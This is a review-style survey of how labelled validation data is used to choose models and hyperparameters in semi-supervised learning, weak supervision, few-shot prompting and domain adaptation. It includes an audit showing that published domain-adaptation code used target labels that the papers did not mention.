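The study compared six semi-supervised methods, three supervised baselines and seven self-supervised methods, which first learn features from unlabelled images and then fit a classifier to the labels. Only the more promising methods were run on AIROGS. Each method had between 25 and 100 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the dataset. In that time, a program repeatedly drew random hyperparameters and trained until the validation score stopped improving, keeping the best checkpoint so far. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. On AIROGS, there was time to try 59 hyperparameter settings for FixMatch and 111 for MixMatch, which trains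 on blends of images and their guessed labels.

For all 16 methods, accuracy on the test images rose more or less steadily as the search went on, so checkpoints that scored higher on a few hundred validation labels tended to do better on new images too. MixMatch beat the best supervised baseline by 12.4 points on PathMNIST, 3.7 on TissueMNIST and 5.7 on AIROGS, and fell 0.2 points short of it on TMED-2. It was the only method that never fell more than a point below the baseline. Pseudo-labelling did worse than the baseline on three of the four datasets, and Mean Teacher did worse on all three where it was run.

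Some of the rise over time would have happened even without choosing among settings, because the early hours include the first full training run. A comparison with hyperparameters carried over from other data provides better evidence.

### Fixed hyperparameters

A researcher who distrusts small validation sets can reuse hyperparameters that worked on other datasets and train on every label. Su, Cheng and Maji did this for a collection of fungus photographs in a 2021 benchmark. Huang and colleagues tested the idea with hyperparameters from CIFAR-10 and from TissueMNIST, training on the training and validation labels together. They compared this with tuning on the same labelled images, where some, often half, were held out for validation.

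Tuning gave the best result in 22 of the 33 combinations of method and collection. Where it lost, it usually lost by less than four points. The exception was FlexMatch, a variant of FixMatch, which reached 67.2 per cent on AIROGS with tuning and 74.5 with the CIFAR-10 settings. Reusing settings from another collection could lead to far larger losses. Mean Teacher on TMED-2 fell from 93.7 per cent to 58.3 with the CIFAR-10 settings. MixMatch on AIROGS fell from 77.1 per cent to 61.8 with the TissueMNIST settings, and its training failed with those from CIFAR-10.

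Tuning also benefited from more computing time in many cases. But without a validation set there is no good way to choose a checkpoint. Huang and colleagues found that neighbouring checkpoints with similar training losses could differ by more than five points in test accuracy.

Fixed settings can work when the datasets are similar. After running 1,000 trials per method, Oliver and colleagues simplified the best settings by hand and found that they could use nearly all of them for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, except the size of the change VAT makes to the image. But it is hard to know beforehand whether two datasets are similar enough. In the medical comparison, settings from TissueMNIST were not consistently better than settings from CIFAR-10, although TissueMNIST seems more similar to the medical data. Reused settings also still depend on labels, since someone normally chose them using validation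 labels from the earlier dataset.

### Why both findings can hold

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small validation set. The pessimistic 2018 result was for validation sets of 100 labels, while the medical comparison used 235 to 600.

The candidates differed even more. Huang and colleagues drew learning rates, which set the size of each training step, from a thousandfold range, and $\lambda$ from a hundredfold range. A search that wide is bound to include some very poor settings, which can be rejected with few labels. On AIROGS, only 60 of the 600 validation images show signs of glaucoma, so chance alone moves a typical model's balanced accuracy by about three points. With that much error, the validation set can still be used to reject a setting that is 15 points worse than another, but not to rank two settings that are one point apart.

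A few hundred labels can therefore be enough for a hospital to choose a decent model, but too few for a researcher to show that one method beats another by a point. Huang and colleagues ranked the methods on test sets of 2,019 to 47,280 labelled images, which a hospital short of labels would not have.

### Getting more from 200 labels

Feng and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200. Each answer then changes accuracy by half a percentage point, so they used a finer score. It counts a correct answer as the probability the model assigned to it, instead of 1, and a wrong answer as 0. If two models are both right on 180 of the 200 images, with average confidence of 95 and 85 per cent on those images, both have 90 per cent accuracy but their scores are 85.5 and 76.5.

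Feng and colleagues found this score useful for comparing similar set-ups, such as a few values of one hyperparameter. It failed when they compared models trained with and without mixup, which trains on blends of two images, because mixup changes how confident a model is. The score rises with confidence as well as accuracy, so it is only safe when the candidates' confidence is comparable. They also reduced the number of choices, for example by giving two hyperparameters of their method the same value.

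With 4,000 training labels, their method reached 94.21 per cent on the test set, against 94.02 for the best competing method in the same codebase. With 1,000 labels, it reached 91.51 per cent, against 90.61. Evidently, a competitive result did not require heavy tuning on thousands of validation labels.

### Tuning pretrained models without labels

Many researchers now start from a vision model pretrained on millions of images and adapt it with a handful of labels per class. It is hard to spare any of those labels for validation. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tuned such models with label-free scores. They computed seven scores for each hyperparameter setting on held-out unlabelled images, ranked the settings by each score, and kept the one with the best average rank.

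They tested this on six collections, with two label budgets for each and between 1 and 80 labels per class. The chosen setting was on average 2.6 points less accurate than the oracle's choice, compared with 8.9 points for a random setting, so the method gained 6.3 points over random choice without any selection labels. Three of the seven scores did almost as well alone, falling 2.8 points short of the oracle, but the worst fell 12.0 points short, worse than choosing at random. Averaging the ranks mainly protects a user who does not know which score to trust. Its gap to the oracle varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points around the average of 2.6.

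With this tuning, the older semi-supervised methods had little advantage over training on the labelled images alone. Zhang and colleagues adapted two pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2, by training only a small number of added parameters. CLIP averaged 55.7 per cent with labelled images alone and between 53.7 and 59.7 with four semi-supervised methods. DINOv2 averaged 56.0 per cent with labelled images alone and at most 50.2 with the same four methods. Imperfect selection could explain some of the smaller differences, but DINOv2's gap of about six points is more than twice the average shortfall. Unlabelled data still helped when several adapted models voted on the pseudo-labels, which raised accuracy to 60.5 per cent for CLIP and 61.2 for DINOv2.

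### Current practice

No single procedure has replaced the large validation set. *Matching Distributions via Optimal Transport for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Taherkhani, Kazemi and colleagues, 2020) repeats the 2018 criticism in an appendix and shows that its validation error becomes less stable on smaller sets. It still uses the 7,325 and 5,000 validation labels, for comparison with earlier results. Huang and colleagues point to a 2022 benchmark that used 23,640 labels for validation and 80 or 400 for training. As recently as 2025, Zhang and colleagues described tuning in this field as "ambiguous and unstandardized".

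Papers from 2026 follow several procedures. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Noisy Proxy Covariates* (2026) splits the labelled examples into training and validation sets, so the labels used for selection are included in the stated label budget. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) tunes on a held-out tenth of the data, using pseudo-labels instead of true ones. This needs no further labels, but a setting can score well by repeating the mistakes in the pseudo-labels.

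*Not All Unlabeled Data Are Equal* (2026), on predicting molecular properties, tests 72 combinations of three methods, four ways of picking unlabelled molecules and six amounts of them. It compares the combination with the lowest error to a supervised baseline. If the same held-out molecules are used both to choose the combination and to measure its error, the best of the 72 will tend to beat the baseline partly by luck.

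Automated search adds many more candidates to choose from. In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write semi-supervised learning programs for the six collections that Zhang and colleagues had used. In oracle results, the agents' best programs beat the best human-designed method in 8 of 12 settings, by up to 21.8 points. When Lin and colleagues chose programs by the feedback score that had guided the agents' search, performance dropped by as much as 47 per cent. Choosing by label-free scores worked well where the scores' assumptions about the data held. Where they did not, using labels to choose among programs could give better results than using them for training.

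## What happens when the selection labels are used for training

Labels used to choose a model could be used to train one instead. Oliver and colleagues raised this objection to the large validation sets used in semi-supervised learning. The objection suggests comparing any method that relies on selection labels with an ordinary supervised model trained on the same labels. Researchers have made this comparison most thoroughly in weak supervision, where the result depends mainly on the number of labels per class.

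### Learning from rules

In weak supervision, people write rules that label data automatically. For film reviews in the IMDb collection, one rule marks a review as favourable if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented", and another marks it as unfavourable if it contains "than this" or "than the film". Each rule covers only some reviews and is sometimes wrong. A majority vote among five such rules is right for about 74 per cent of the reviews. A neural network then trains on these *weak labels*. *Clean* labels are those that people assigned with care.

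The network can become more accurate than the labels it learned from. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, attribute this to pretraining. They compared versions of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on between 1 million and 100 billion words. Early in training on weak labels, the predictions of the version with the most pretraining matched the clean labels better than the weak ones. Later it began to reproduce the labeling rules' mistakes. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on when training stops, and researchers usually choose that point with clean validation labels.

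### Choosing with clean labels, weak labels or none

Zhu and colleagues tested five methods on eight collections from WRENCH, a standard benchmark for weak supervision. Four collections are for classifying texts, two for identifying relations between things mentioned in a sentence, and two for finding names. All five methods used RoBERTa-base, the version with the most pretraining. The simplest method only trains the network on the weak labels. BOND and COSINE add rounds of training on the network's own predictions. L2R and MLC use the clean validation labels more directly. L2R uses them to decide how much weight each weakly labelled example gets, and MLC uses them to correct the weak labels.

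The researchers then chose hyperparameters and stopping times in three ways. They used clean validation labels, weak validation labels produced by the same rules, or no validation data at all, in which case they drew five hyperparameter settings at random. L2R and MLC cannot run without validation data, so they missed the last condition. The measure was the relative gain over the rules:

$$G = \frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{rules}}}{P_{\text{rules}}}$$

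Here $P$ is accuracy or a similar score on test data. The rules can label new texts by themselves, so a network that scores no higher than the rules is not worth training.

Every method beat the rules when clean validation labels were used for selection. When the validation labels were weak, the methods barely beat the rules and did no better than with random settings, probably because a network scores higher on weak labels when it repeats the rules' mistakes. Almost all of the improvement over the rules therefore depended on selection with clean labels, although this selection could find a good network only because training on weak labels had produced one.

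Selection needed few labels. WRENCH supplies between 178 and 12,000 clean validation examples per collection, from which Zhu and colleagues drew 5 to 50 per class and used them only for selection. In most cases a handful was enough to beat the rules, and gains levelled off at around 30 per class, or about 200 sentences on name-finding tasks. On IMDb, however, most methods kept improving as the sample grew.

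### Training on the same labels

Zhu and colleagues had to train the supervised model for comparison without using additional labels to select its settings. They picked one set of hyperparameters at random from published ranges, used it for every dataset, trained for 6,000 steps and kept the final state. When trained on the full validation sets, this model beat all the weak-supervision methods in all but one case.

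With smaller samples, they compared COSINE with four ways of training on the clean labels. At around five labels per class, COSINE was still ahead. At ten, LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, beat COSINE on three of the four text classification tasks. On the two relation tasks, beating COSINE often took 10 to 20 labels per class. For finding names, 50 clean sentences were enough on one collection and 400 on the other. Those 400 are only 0.3 per cent of the number of weakly labelled sentences that COSINE learned from.

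AGNews, a collection of news articles to sort by topic, was the exception among the text tasks. Even at 20 labels per class, COSINE was about a point ahead of LoRA, while adapters, a technique similar to LoRA, were ahead of COSINE. A user would not know in advance to prefer adapters. Choosing the best of four training methods from the test results is a small oracle selection, so the crossover at ten labels makes training look slightly better than it would in practice.

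### Using the labels for both

The same labels can also serve twice. In the two-phase baseline, a network first learns from weak labels, with clean labels deciding when to stop, and then continues training on those clean labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, list the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues obtained on the six classification tasks, in per cent:

| Collection | Train, 5 per class | Select, 5 | Both, 5 | Train, 50 per class | Select, 50 | Both, 50 |
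|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 77.0 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 88.2 |
| Yelp | 74.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 95.0 | 82.0 | 91.0 |
| IMDb | 70.5 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 88.0 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| TREC | 63.0 | 64.0 | 84.0 | 93.0 | 68.0 | 94.0 |
| ChemProt | 42.0 | 51.0 | 59.0 | 72.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 |
| SemEval | 72.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 86.2 | 82.0 | 91.0 |

"Train" means training on clean labels alone, and "select" means training on weak labels and using the clean ones only to choose a model. SemEval has too few validation examples for 50 per class, so its larger sample has at most 20.

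Selection beat training on all six tasks with five labels per class, but training did better on all six with 50. On average, the increase from five to 50 labels added 4 points to selection and 21 to training. This is consistent with the fact that more labels cannot improve a good candidate once selection has found it, while a model in training can keep learning from new examples.

Doing both worked best at five labels per class, averaging 13 points above training alone, so the weak labels helped a lot. At the larger sample size, the advantage was 0.2 points. The second phase also removed most of the differences between methods. Afterward, the simplest method matched or beat COSINE and L2R, which need far more computing.

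Zhang and colleagues reran the comparison and found similar results, except that at five labels per class, continuing to train on the clean labels lowered accuracy from 86.3 to 82.0 per cent on AGNews and from 81.9 to 79.4 on IMDb. Those samples contain only 20 and 10 labels. With so few, it can be safer to use them only to choose a model.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the proportion of clean labels that agreed with the rules. Accuracy after the second phase was highest when about half agreed, and it fell substantially once more than 70 per cent did. The clean labels were most useful where they contradicted the rules. Similarly, a label helps to choose between two candidate models only where their outputs differ.

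These experiments are evidence against using thousands of clean labels only for selection, but they do not show that weak supervision is worthless. All eight datasets are in English, where RoBERTa's pretraining lets a supervised model learn from very few examples. Zhu and colleagues expect weak supervision to do better in languages without a comparable pretrained model.

### Where weak labels still pay

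Sam and Kolter (2022), in *Losses over Labels*, had already run a version of this test. Their method penalises the model for disagreeing with each rule and for ignoring the words the rule looks for. They describe the rival methods as needing no labelled data, but note that WRENCH's validation sets are often large enough to train a supervised model. They therefore varied the number of selection labels from 10 to 100 per class and trained a supervised baseline on the same labels. They single out YouTube, one of their five datasets, as one where their method beat every other, including that baseline.

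In a direct reply to Zhu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues argue that the WRENCH tasks are too easy, with few classes, balanced data and sometimes careless rules. For each task they looked for the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which supervised training catches up with the better of weak supervision and the two-phase baseline. It was below 200 labels on four of six WRENCH tasks. They then assembled harder tasks, including Banking77 (sorting bank customers' queries into 77 kinds), Amazon31 (sorting product reviews into 31 categories) and Claude9 (finding eight kinds of unfair term in online contracts). The crossover point was above 1,000 labels on Banking77 and Amazon31. On Claude9, supervised training had still not caught up with all 200 available labels.

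| Collection | Clean labels | Clean labels only | Weak labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 250 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| Banking77 | 500 | 75.2 | 82.2 |
| Banking77 | 1,000 | 84.9 | 86.5 |
| Amazon31 | 726 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Amazon31 | 5,805 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| ChemProt, new rules | 401 | 68.4 | 72.6 |
| ChemProt, new rules | 803 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Claude9 | 100 | 25.3 | 48.3 |
| Claude9 | 200 | 34.7 | 58.2 |

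The figures are accuracies in per cent, except for Claude9, where Zhang and colleagues used F1 because more than 90 per cent of the sentences belong to one class. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that a model identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. They averaged the scores over classes.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels on Banking77 is only 13 per class, close to the ten per class at which Zhu and colleagues saw training on the labels overtake COSINE. Weak labels can also stay ahead until there are many clean labels, even when their advantage is small. On Amazon31, they still led at 726 clean labels, but by only one point.

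The count of clean labels also omits the labelled examples that people studied before writing the rules, about 250 for Banking77 and Amazon31 and 24 for Claude9. On Banking77, training on weak labels and then on 250 clean ones gave 75.2 per cent accuracy. Supervised training gave the same accuracy with 500 labels, about as many as the first approach used in total, including those behind the rules. The case for weak supervision is stronger on Claude9, where using it with 100 clean labels, plus the 24 behind the rules, scored well above supervised training on 200. Claude9's unfair terms are rare, so a random sample contains few of them, and a law graduate student wrote the rules.

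Rules can also be reused across languages. Zhang and colleagues used a multilingual collection of spoken requests to a digital assistant. They translated the Chinese and Japanese requests into English, applied the English rules instead of writing new ones, and trained models in the original languages. Supervised training needed more than 1,000 labels in each language to match these models.

### Unsupervised parsers

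A parser divides a sentence into nested phrases. Unsupervised parsers learn to do this from plain text, but many researchers had tuned theirs on the annotated development set of a *Wall Street Journal* collection, which has 1,700 sentences. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, tuned four such parsers on 0, 15, 55 and 1,700 of the annotated sentences, and trained a supervised parser on the same ones. With no annotations, they tuned by label-free scores, such as how well the model predicts text. The results are F1 scores for the phrases found:

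| Annotated sentences | PRPN | DIORA | Compound PCFG | ON-LSTM | Supervised | Supervised, with extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 46.6 | 39.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
| 15 | 44.6 | 47.7 | 39.2 | 51.5 | 42.1 | 53.4 |
| 55 | 44.7 | 47.6 | 39.2 | 51.1 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| 1,700 | 44.9 | 48.0 | 39.2 | 52.0 | 81.2 | 85.1 |

Choosing the ON-LSTM model with 15 labeled sentences raised its score by 12.5 points over choosing without labels, and using all 1,700 added only another half point. Labels made no difference for Compound PCFG.

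The supervised parser used ten of the 15 sentences for training and five for tuning. On its own, it scored 9 points below ON-LSTM. It scored higher than ON-LSTM after two extra steps: making new sentences by swapping phrases between the annotated ones, and then retraining on the parser's own output for unannotated text. This retraining also helps unsupervised parsers, so Shi and colleagues applied it to both kinds. On another part of the collection, again with 15 annotated sentences, ON-LSTM scored 52.1 and the supervised parser 56.6. With 1,700 sentences, the supervised parser was over 30 points ahead.

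Part of that lead may come from learning the annotators' conventions. Shi and colleagues point out that an unsupervised parser could find sensible phrases that the annotators would have marked differently. Training on the labels can teach a parser these conventions, while selection can only favour a parser that already happens to follow them.

### Language models that learn from a few examples

Perez and colleagues distinguish "tuned" few-shot learning, which uses extra validation labels to choose prompts or hyperparameters, from "true" few-shot learning, which uses only the few training examples. They argue that the fair comparison for a tuned method is a supervised model trained on both the training and validation labels.

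Besides prompts, Perez and colleagues examined ADAPET, then the best few-shot method on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. ADAPET learns from 32 examples per task, but its developers had used validation labels to choose the stopping time and another hyperparameter. Perez and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of these two settings. The average score was 73.9. Taking the worst combination for each task gave an average of 69.4, and taking the best gave 77.2. They then chose combinations using only the 32 examples, by repeatedly training on some and testing on the others. This gave 73.0 or 73.4, depending on how they split the examples, no better than choosing at random. ADAPET's published score was 77.3. Without the validation labels, it scored below two earlier methods, whose published scores were 74.1 and 76.8.

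The 3.3-point gap between the average and the best is an upper estimate of what validation labels contributed, because the researchers chose the best combination on the same examples they used to score it. Still, 32 labels were too few to choose a combination here, while a handful were enough in weak supervision. The 32 had to be used for both training and testing, and most candidates were probably only a few points apart. Preliminary results suggested that beating the average hyperparameters would take several thousand examples.

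### Prompts and image models since 2024

Language models have since become much better at following instructions, and programs now search for the best wording of those instructions. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, note that researchers often call such methods "zero-shot", meaning that they use no examples, even though the search scores each instruction on a labelled validation set. They asked what happens if some of those labelled questions go into the prompt as worked examples. The model then learns from the examples' content, although its parameters stay the same.

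One study used a fifth of each task's questions for validation. With a standard instruction and no examples, Google's PaLM 2 averaged 60.3 per cent on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The best of four methods for searching over instructions raised this to 68.1. Keeping the standard instruction and adding three random validation questions, with correct answers the model had produced, gave 66.9 without any search. Searching for the best three examples gave 72.9, and searching over both instructions and examples gave 77.3. The labels were therefore more useful when the model could also see them than when they served only to choose an instruction. On MMLU, a broad set of examination questions, searching over instructions raised validation accuracy about as much as searching over examples, but less of the gain from instructions carried over to new questions.

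Recent studies still use many labels to choose prompts. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) allows up to 200 training and 300 validation examples. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100 to 300 examples in total, half to find the current prompt's mistakes and half to choose among revised prompts.

The result is even clearer for models that link images with text, which can classify a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each class. Given a few labelled photographs per class, many methods blend the description with the average photograph, in a ratio that someone has to choose. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, favoured the blend by choosing the ratio using the test labels. Across nine collections and five models, with 2 to 16 photographs per class, the blend averaged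 72.8 per cent. CLAP, a simple classifier trained on the same photographs without any validation labels, averaged 75.2 per cent, so even choosing the ratio on the test labels could not make up for how little the blend learned from its examples.

In the same study, selection labels helped a different method, GDA, a great deal when training labels were scarce. With two photographs per class, GDA scored 57.8 per cent at its default setting, 64.6 when Li and colleagues tuned it by holding out one training photograph at a time, and 70.2 when they tuned it on separate validation labels. With 16 per class, the scores were 79.2, 79.0 and 79.5.

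Despite such findings, researchers do not always count selection labels in the label budget. *LAMP* (2026), which studies the same kind of model, states that its budget excludes labelled validation images. For ImageNet, it follows earlier work in using the same 50,000 images to choose parameters and to report accuracy. For medical models, *Few-Shot, Now for Real* (2025) reports that existing methods lose accuracy without a validation set and balanced classes, and sometimes do worse than using no examples.

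Holding out part of a small label budget for validation does not guarantee a good choice of model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It* (2026) describes a search over settings that used ten labelled examples per task or class, with some held out for validation. A setting's lead on the held-out examples did not predict its lead on the test set. *Geometric Consistency Based Label-Free Validation for Checkpoint Selection in Audio Active Learning* (2026) starts with unlabelled recordings, where any validation set would use part of the annotation budget, and looks for ways to choose checkpoints without one.

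### Four controls

A report on a method that uses selection labels needs four results, all from the same pool of labels:

| Control | Use of the clean labels | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | None: fixed settings, or an average over random ones | What the method achieves unaided |
| Selection without clean labels | None: weak labels or a label-free score | How much of the choice a user can make for free |
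| Selection with clean labels | Choosing only | The selection gain, compared with random settings |
| Training on clean labels | Training a standard supervised model | Whether the labels were better spent on training |

The supervised model's settings must either be fixed in advance, as in the weak-supervision experiments, or chosen on a validation set taken from the same labeled examples, as in the parsing experiments. If the method produces a trained model, Zhu and colleagues also ask for a comparison with the two-phase baseline, since it can beat both selection and training alone.

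Experiments should use more than one label count, because the order of the results can reverse between 5 and 50 labels per class. Each count should include labels that people looked at while writing rules or prompts. Perez and colleagues ask researchers to list every candidate they considered and not to borrow hyperparameters that someone else tuned on the same benchmark. In domain adaptation, the fourth control is to train on the source data and the labelled target examples together.

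## Domain adaptation: what the papers said and what their code did

Between 2015 and 2021, papers on unsupervised domain adaptation reported ever larger gains from methods that train without target labels. Musgrave and colleagues checked the released code and found that most of it used those labels to choose which model to report. When they tuned old and new algorithms equally, the newer ones lost much of their lead.

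### How DANN works

Many of these papers compare their results with the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, build it from three connected networks. The feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. The classifier predicts the species from the features, and the domain discriminator predicts from the same features whether the image is a photograph or a drawing. In their image experiments, each training step used 128 images, half from each domain:

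1. The feature extractor computes features for all the images.
2. The classifier predicts the species in the photographs. Comparing its answers with the labels gives the classification loss $L_y$.
3. The discriminator predicts the domain of every image, which gives the domain loss $L_d$.
4. Training adjusts the classifier to lower $L_y$ and the discriminator to lower $L_d$. It adjusts the feature extractor to lower $L_y$ but to raise $L_d$.

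The full objective is

$$E = L_y(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda L_d(\theta_f, \theta_d)$$

where $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of the feature extractor, classifier and discriminator. Training looks for the $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ that minimise $E$ and the $\theta_d$ that maximises it. With a step size of $\mu$, the feature extractor changes by

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

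The minus sign in front of $\lambda$ is unusual. Ganin and Lempitsky's earlier paper, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), implements it with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator. The layer passes features forward unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient, which gives the direction of each parameter's change, by $-\lambda$. Standard software can then train all three networks together.

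If training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer tell drawings from photographs, and a classifier that learned from photographs may also work on drawings. The justification is a bound on the error in the target domain. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, it is

$$R_T \le R_S + d + \beta$$

Here $R_T$ and $R_S$ are the error rates on target and source, and $d$ measures how easily a classifier can tell the domains apart. The last term, $\beta$, is the lowest combined error any single classifier could reach on both domains.

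### Why adaptation can do harm

DANN lowers $R_S$ and $d$, but nothing in its loss controls $\beta$, because computing $\beta$ requires species labels for the drawings. The feature extractor could place drawn cats among photographed dogs without making the domains any easier for the discriminator to tell apart.

Such mistakes are sometimes unavoidable. Suppose half the photographs show cats, but 80 per cent of the drawings do. If the two sets of features match perfectly, a classifier that is always right on photographs will label half the drawings as cats, so it must be wrong on at least 30 per cent of them. A large $\lambda$ pushes training towards this outcome, while a $\lambda$ near zero leaves the model unadapted.

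The stopping time matters too. Ganin and colleagues raised $\lambda$ during training on images according to

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + \exp(-10p)} - 1$$

where $p$ is the share of training completed. The weight is 0.46 after a tenth of the run and 0.99 by the halfway point. On Office31, target accuracy slipped slightly late in training while source accuracy was still rising, so source accuracy would not have shown when to stop. The slip was larger without the discriminator.

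Later methods can fail much more badly. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning is All You Need for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, tested AaD, which adapts a trained source model without using the source data again. On Office31, AaD averaged 88.7 per cent at its published learning rate but 38.1 per cent at ten times that rate, well below the unadapted model's 77.6 per cent. Lee and colleagues also observe that most papers on source-free methods do not clearly explain how they chose their hyperparameters.

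Ganin and colleagues explained how they chose hyperparameters. For product reviews, they used reverse validation, which trains a second model on the first one's target predictions and tests it on labelled source data. Across twelve pairs of product types, DANN beat the same network without adaptation nine times, tied once and lost twice, with differences from −1.4 to +2.2 points. For images, where a search would have taken too much computation, they used the fixed schedule for $\lambda$ and adjusted the learning rate using source data. They used target labels to tune a rival method, which made the comparison harder for DANN. On MNIST to MNISTM, which moves from plain handwritten digits to digits over patches of colour photographs, DANN raised accuracy from 52.3 to 76.7 per cent, while the rival reached 56.9. From MNIST to house numbers, DANN did not improve on the unadapted model's accuracy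 of about 25 per cent.

### An audit of 49 papers

By 2019, researchers were choosing models in several incompatible ways. In *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, You, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that some papers used one set of hyperparameters for every task in a dataset without making clear where the values came from. They suspected that someone had tuned these values on the target labels of one task. Other papers used source accuracy, labelled target data or a label-free score. The team considered it unfair to compare results from models chosen in such different ways, and proposed a label-free score called deep embedded validation (DEV). It averages a model's errors on source examples, giving more weight to examples that resemble the target data.

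Musgrave and colleagues compared what papers said with what their code did. They read 49 papers accepted at seven leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. Of these, 35 had an official code repository:

| Method of choosing | Papers that state it | Repositories that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all target labels | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy on some target labels | 3 | 2 |
| Target labels for hyperparameters, a label-free score for stopping | 0 | 1 |
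| Source accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Source accuracy and distance between domains | 2 | 0 |
| Uncertainty of target predictions | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse validation | 2 | 0 |
| Importance-weighted validation | 2 | 0 |
| DEV | 2 | 0 |

Of the 35 repositories, 33 used target labels for at least part of model selection. Only eleven papers named a selection method, and the code matched the paper in two of those cases. Six papers reported using reverse validation, importance-weighted validation (a forerunner of DEV) or DEV, all of which work without target labels. In five of the six, the code selected models using target labels, and in the sixth it used the uncertainty of the model's predictions.

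Most of this was hidden labelled selection, since the papers presented their methods as unsupervised and did not mention the labels. The code is imperfect evidence of what the researchers did, because they may have chosen settings with a separate program they never released. But anyone who runs the published code to reproduce a result is using oracle selection.

Meanwhile, the reported gains grew. For each year, Musgrave and colleagues averaged the best algorithm's lead over DANN across papers on each task, then took the largest average. For OfficeHome, which has pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles, this figure rose from 4.0 points in 2017 to 20.3 in 2021. For Office31, it rose from 1.2 to 15.7. Researchers seldom reran the older methods, so they could be comparing a carefully tuned new algorithm with a result obtained years earlier.

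Even the accuracy of the unadapted baseline depended on whose code produced it. In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) switched off adaptation in the published code of several methods and trained on source data alone. The accuracies should have been the same but varied considerably. The programs differed in ways unrelated to adaptation, such as how deep the classifier was and whether they averaged predictions over ten crops of each test image.

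### The lead under equal tuning

Musgrave and colleagues reimplemented algorithms from 20 papers, along with DANN and other simple baselines, and ran them on 19 transfer tasks. One was MNIST to MNISTM, six came from Office31 and twelve from OfficeHome. For each algorithm and task, they tried 100 random hyperparameter settings, picked the best using target labels, and trained four more models with it. They repeated the search with adaptation applied at a different layer. The results are averages of five runs, measured on target images not used for training.

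The table gives the best algorithm's lead, in points, on the task where that lead was largest:

| Collection | Compared with | Papers from 2021 | Equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office31 | Unadapted model | 26.5 | 16.4 |
| Office31 | DANN | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| OfficeHome | Unadapted model | 32.5 | 12.7 |
| OfficeHome | DANN | 20.3 | 7.9 |

The task with the largest lead varied. The 20.3-point lead over DANN was in adapting product photographs to art. With equal tuning, DANN was only 3.5 points behind the best algorithm on that task.

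The new experiment also used target labels, so removing them cannot explain the smaller leads. Better-tuned baselines are a more likely cause. On MNIST to MNISTM, for example, DANN reached 93.8 per cent, 17 points more than in the 2015 paper, although differences in the network and training may explain part of the increase.

Real differences remained between the algorithms. Across the twelve OfficeHome tasks, the unadapted model averaged 62.6 per cent accuracy, DANN 65.7, and the best algorithm, MCC, 69.8. MCC trains the model not to confuse classes on target images. Seven of the 29 algorithms and combinations averaged less than the unadapted model, even when their settings were chosen using target labels.

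The setup may have held some algorithms back. To keep the search manageable, Musgrave and colleagues used the same optimiser, weight decay, batch size and learning-rate schedule for every algorithm, and one learning rate for all parts of a model. They set images aside for testing, which made the training sets a fifth smaller than usual. This matters most on Office31, where one domain has only 498 images. They also averaged accuracy over classes rather than images, so their absolute figures are not directly comparable with published ones.

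### The cost of choosing without target labels

In a second experiment, Musgrave and colleagues repeated the search on eleven of the tasks and recorded a label-free score, the source accuracy and the target accuracy for each of 1.36 million checkpoints. They could then see which checkpoint a user would have picked from all the algorithms, settings and stopping times together.

They tested three scores. One was DEV. Another, information maximisation (IM), favours predictions that are individually confident but spread over many classes. The last, soft neighbourhood density (SND), favours models that give target images many close neighbours. The table shows the target accuracy of the chosen checkpoints, in per cent, after discarding those with less than 98 per cent of the unadapted model's source accuracy:

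| Score | MNIST to MNISTM | Oracle on that task | Average, 11 tasks | Oracle average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM | 54.1 | 95.2 | 68.7 | 82.6 |
| DEV | 67.0 | 95.3 | 67.5 | 82.4 |
| SND | 10.0 | 93.4 | 3.2 | 82.2 |
| SND, reversed | 53.6 | 93.4 | 63.8 | 82.2 |

On MNIST to MNISTM, choosing models by IM instead of by target labels lowered accuracy by 41 points. The best algorithm in the earlier experiment had beaten DANN by only about 2 points on this task. Very little of the 41-point gap is due to chance, because each accuracy was measured on about 59,000 images. Over the eleven tasks, models chosen by the scores that worked at all were 14 to 18 points less accurate than those chosen by the oracle.

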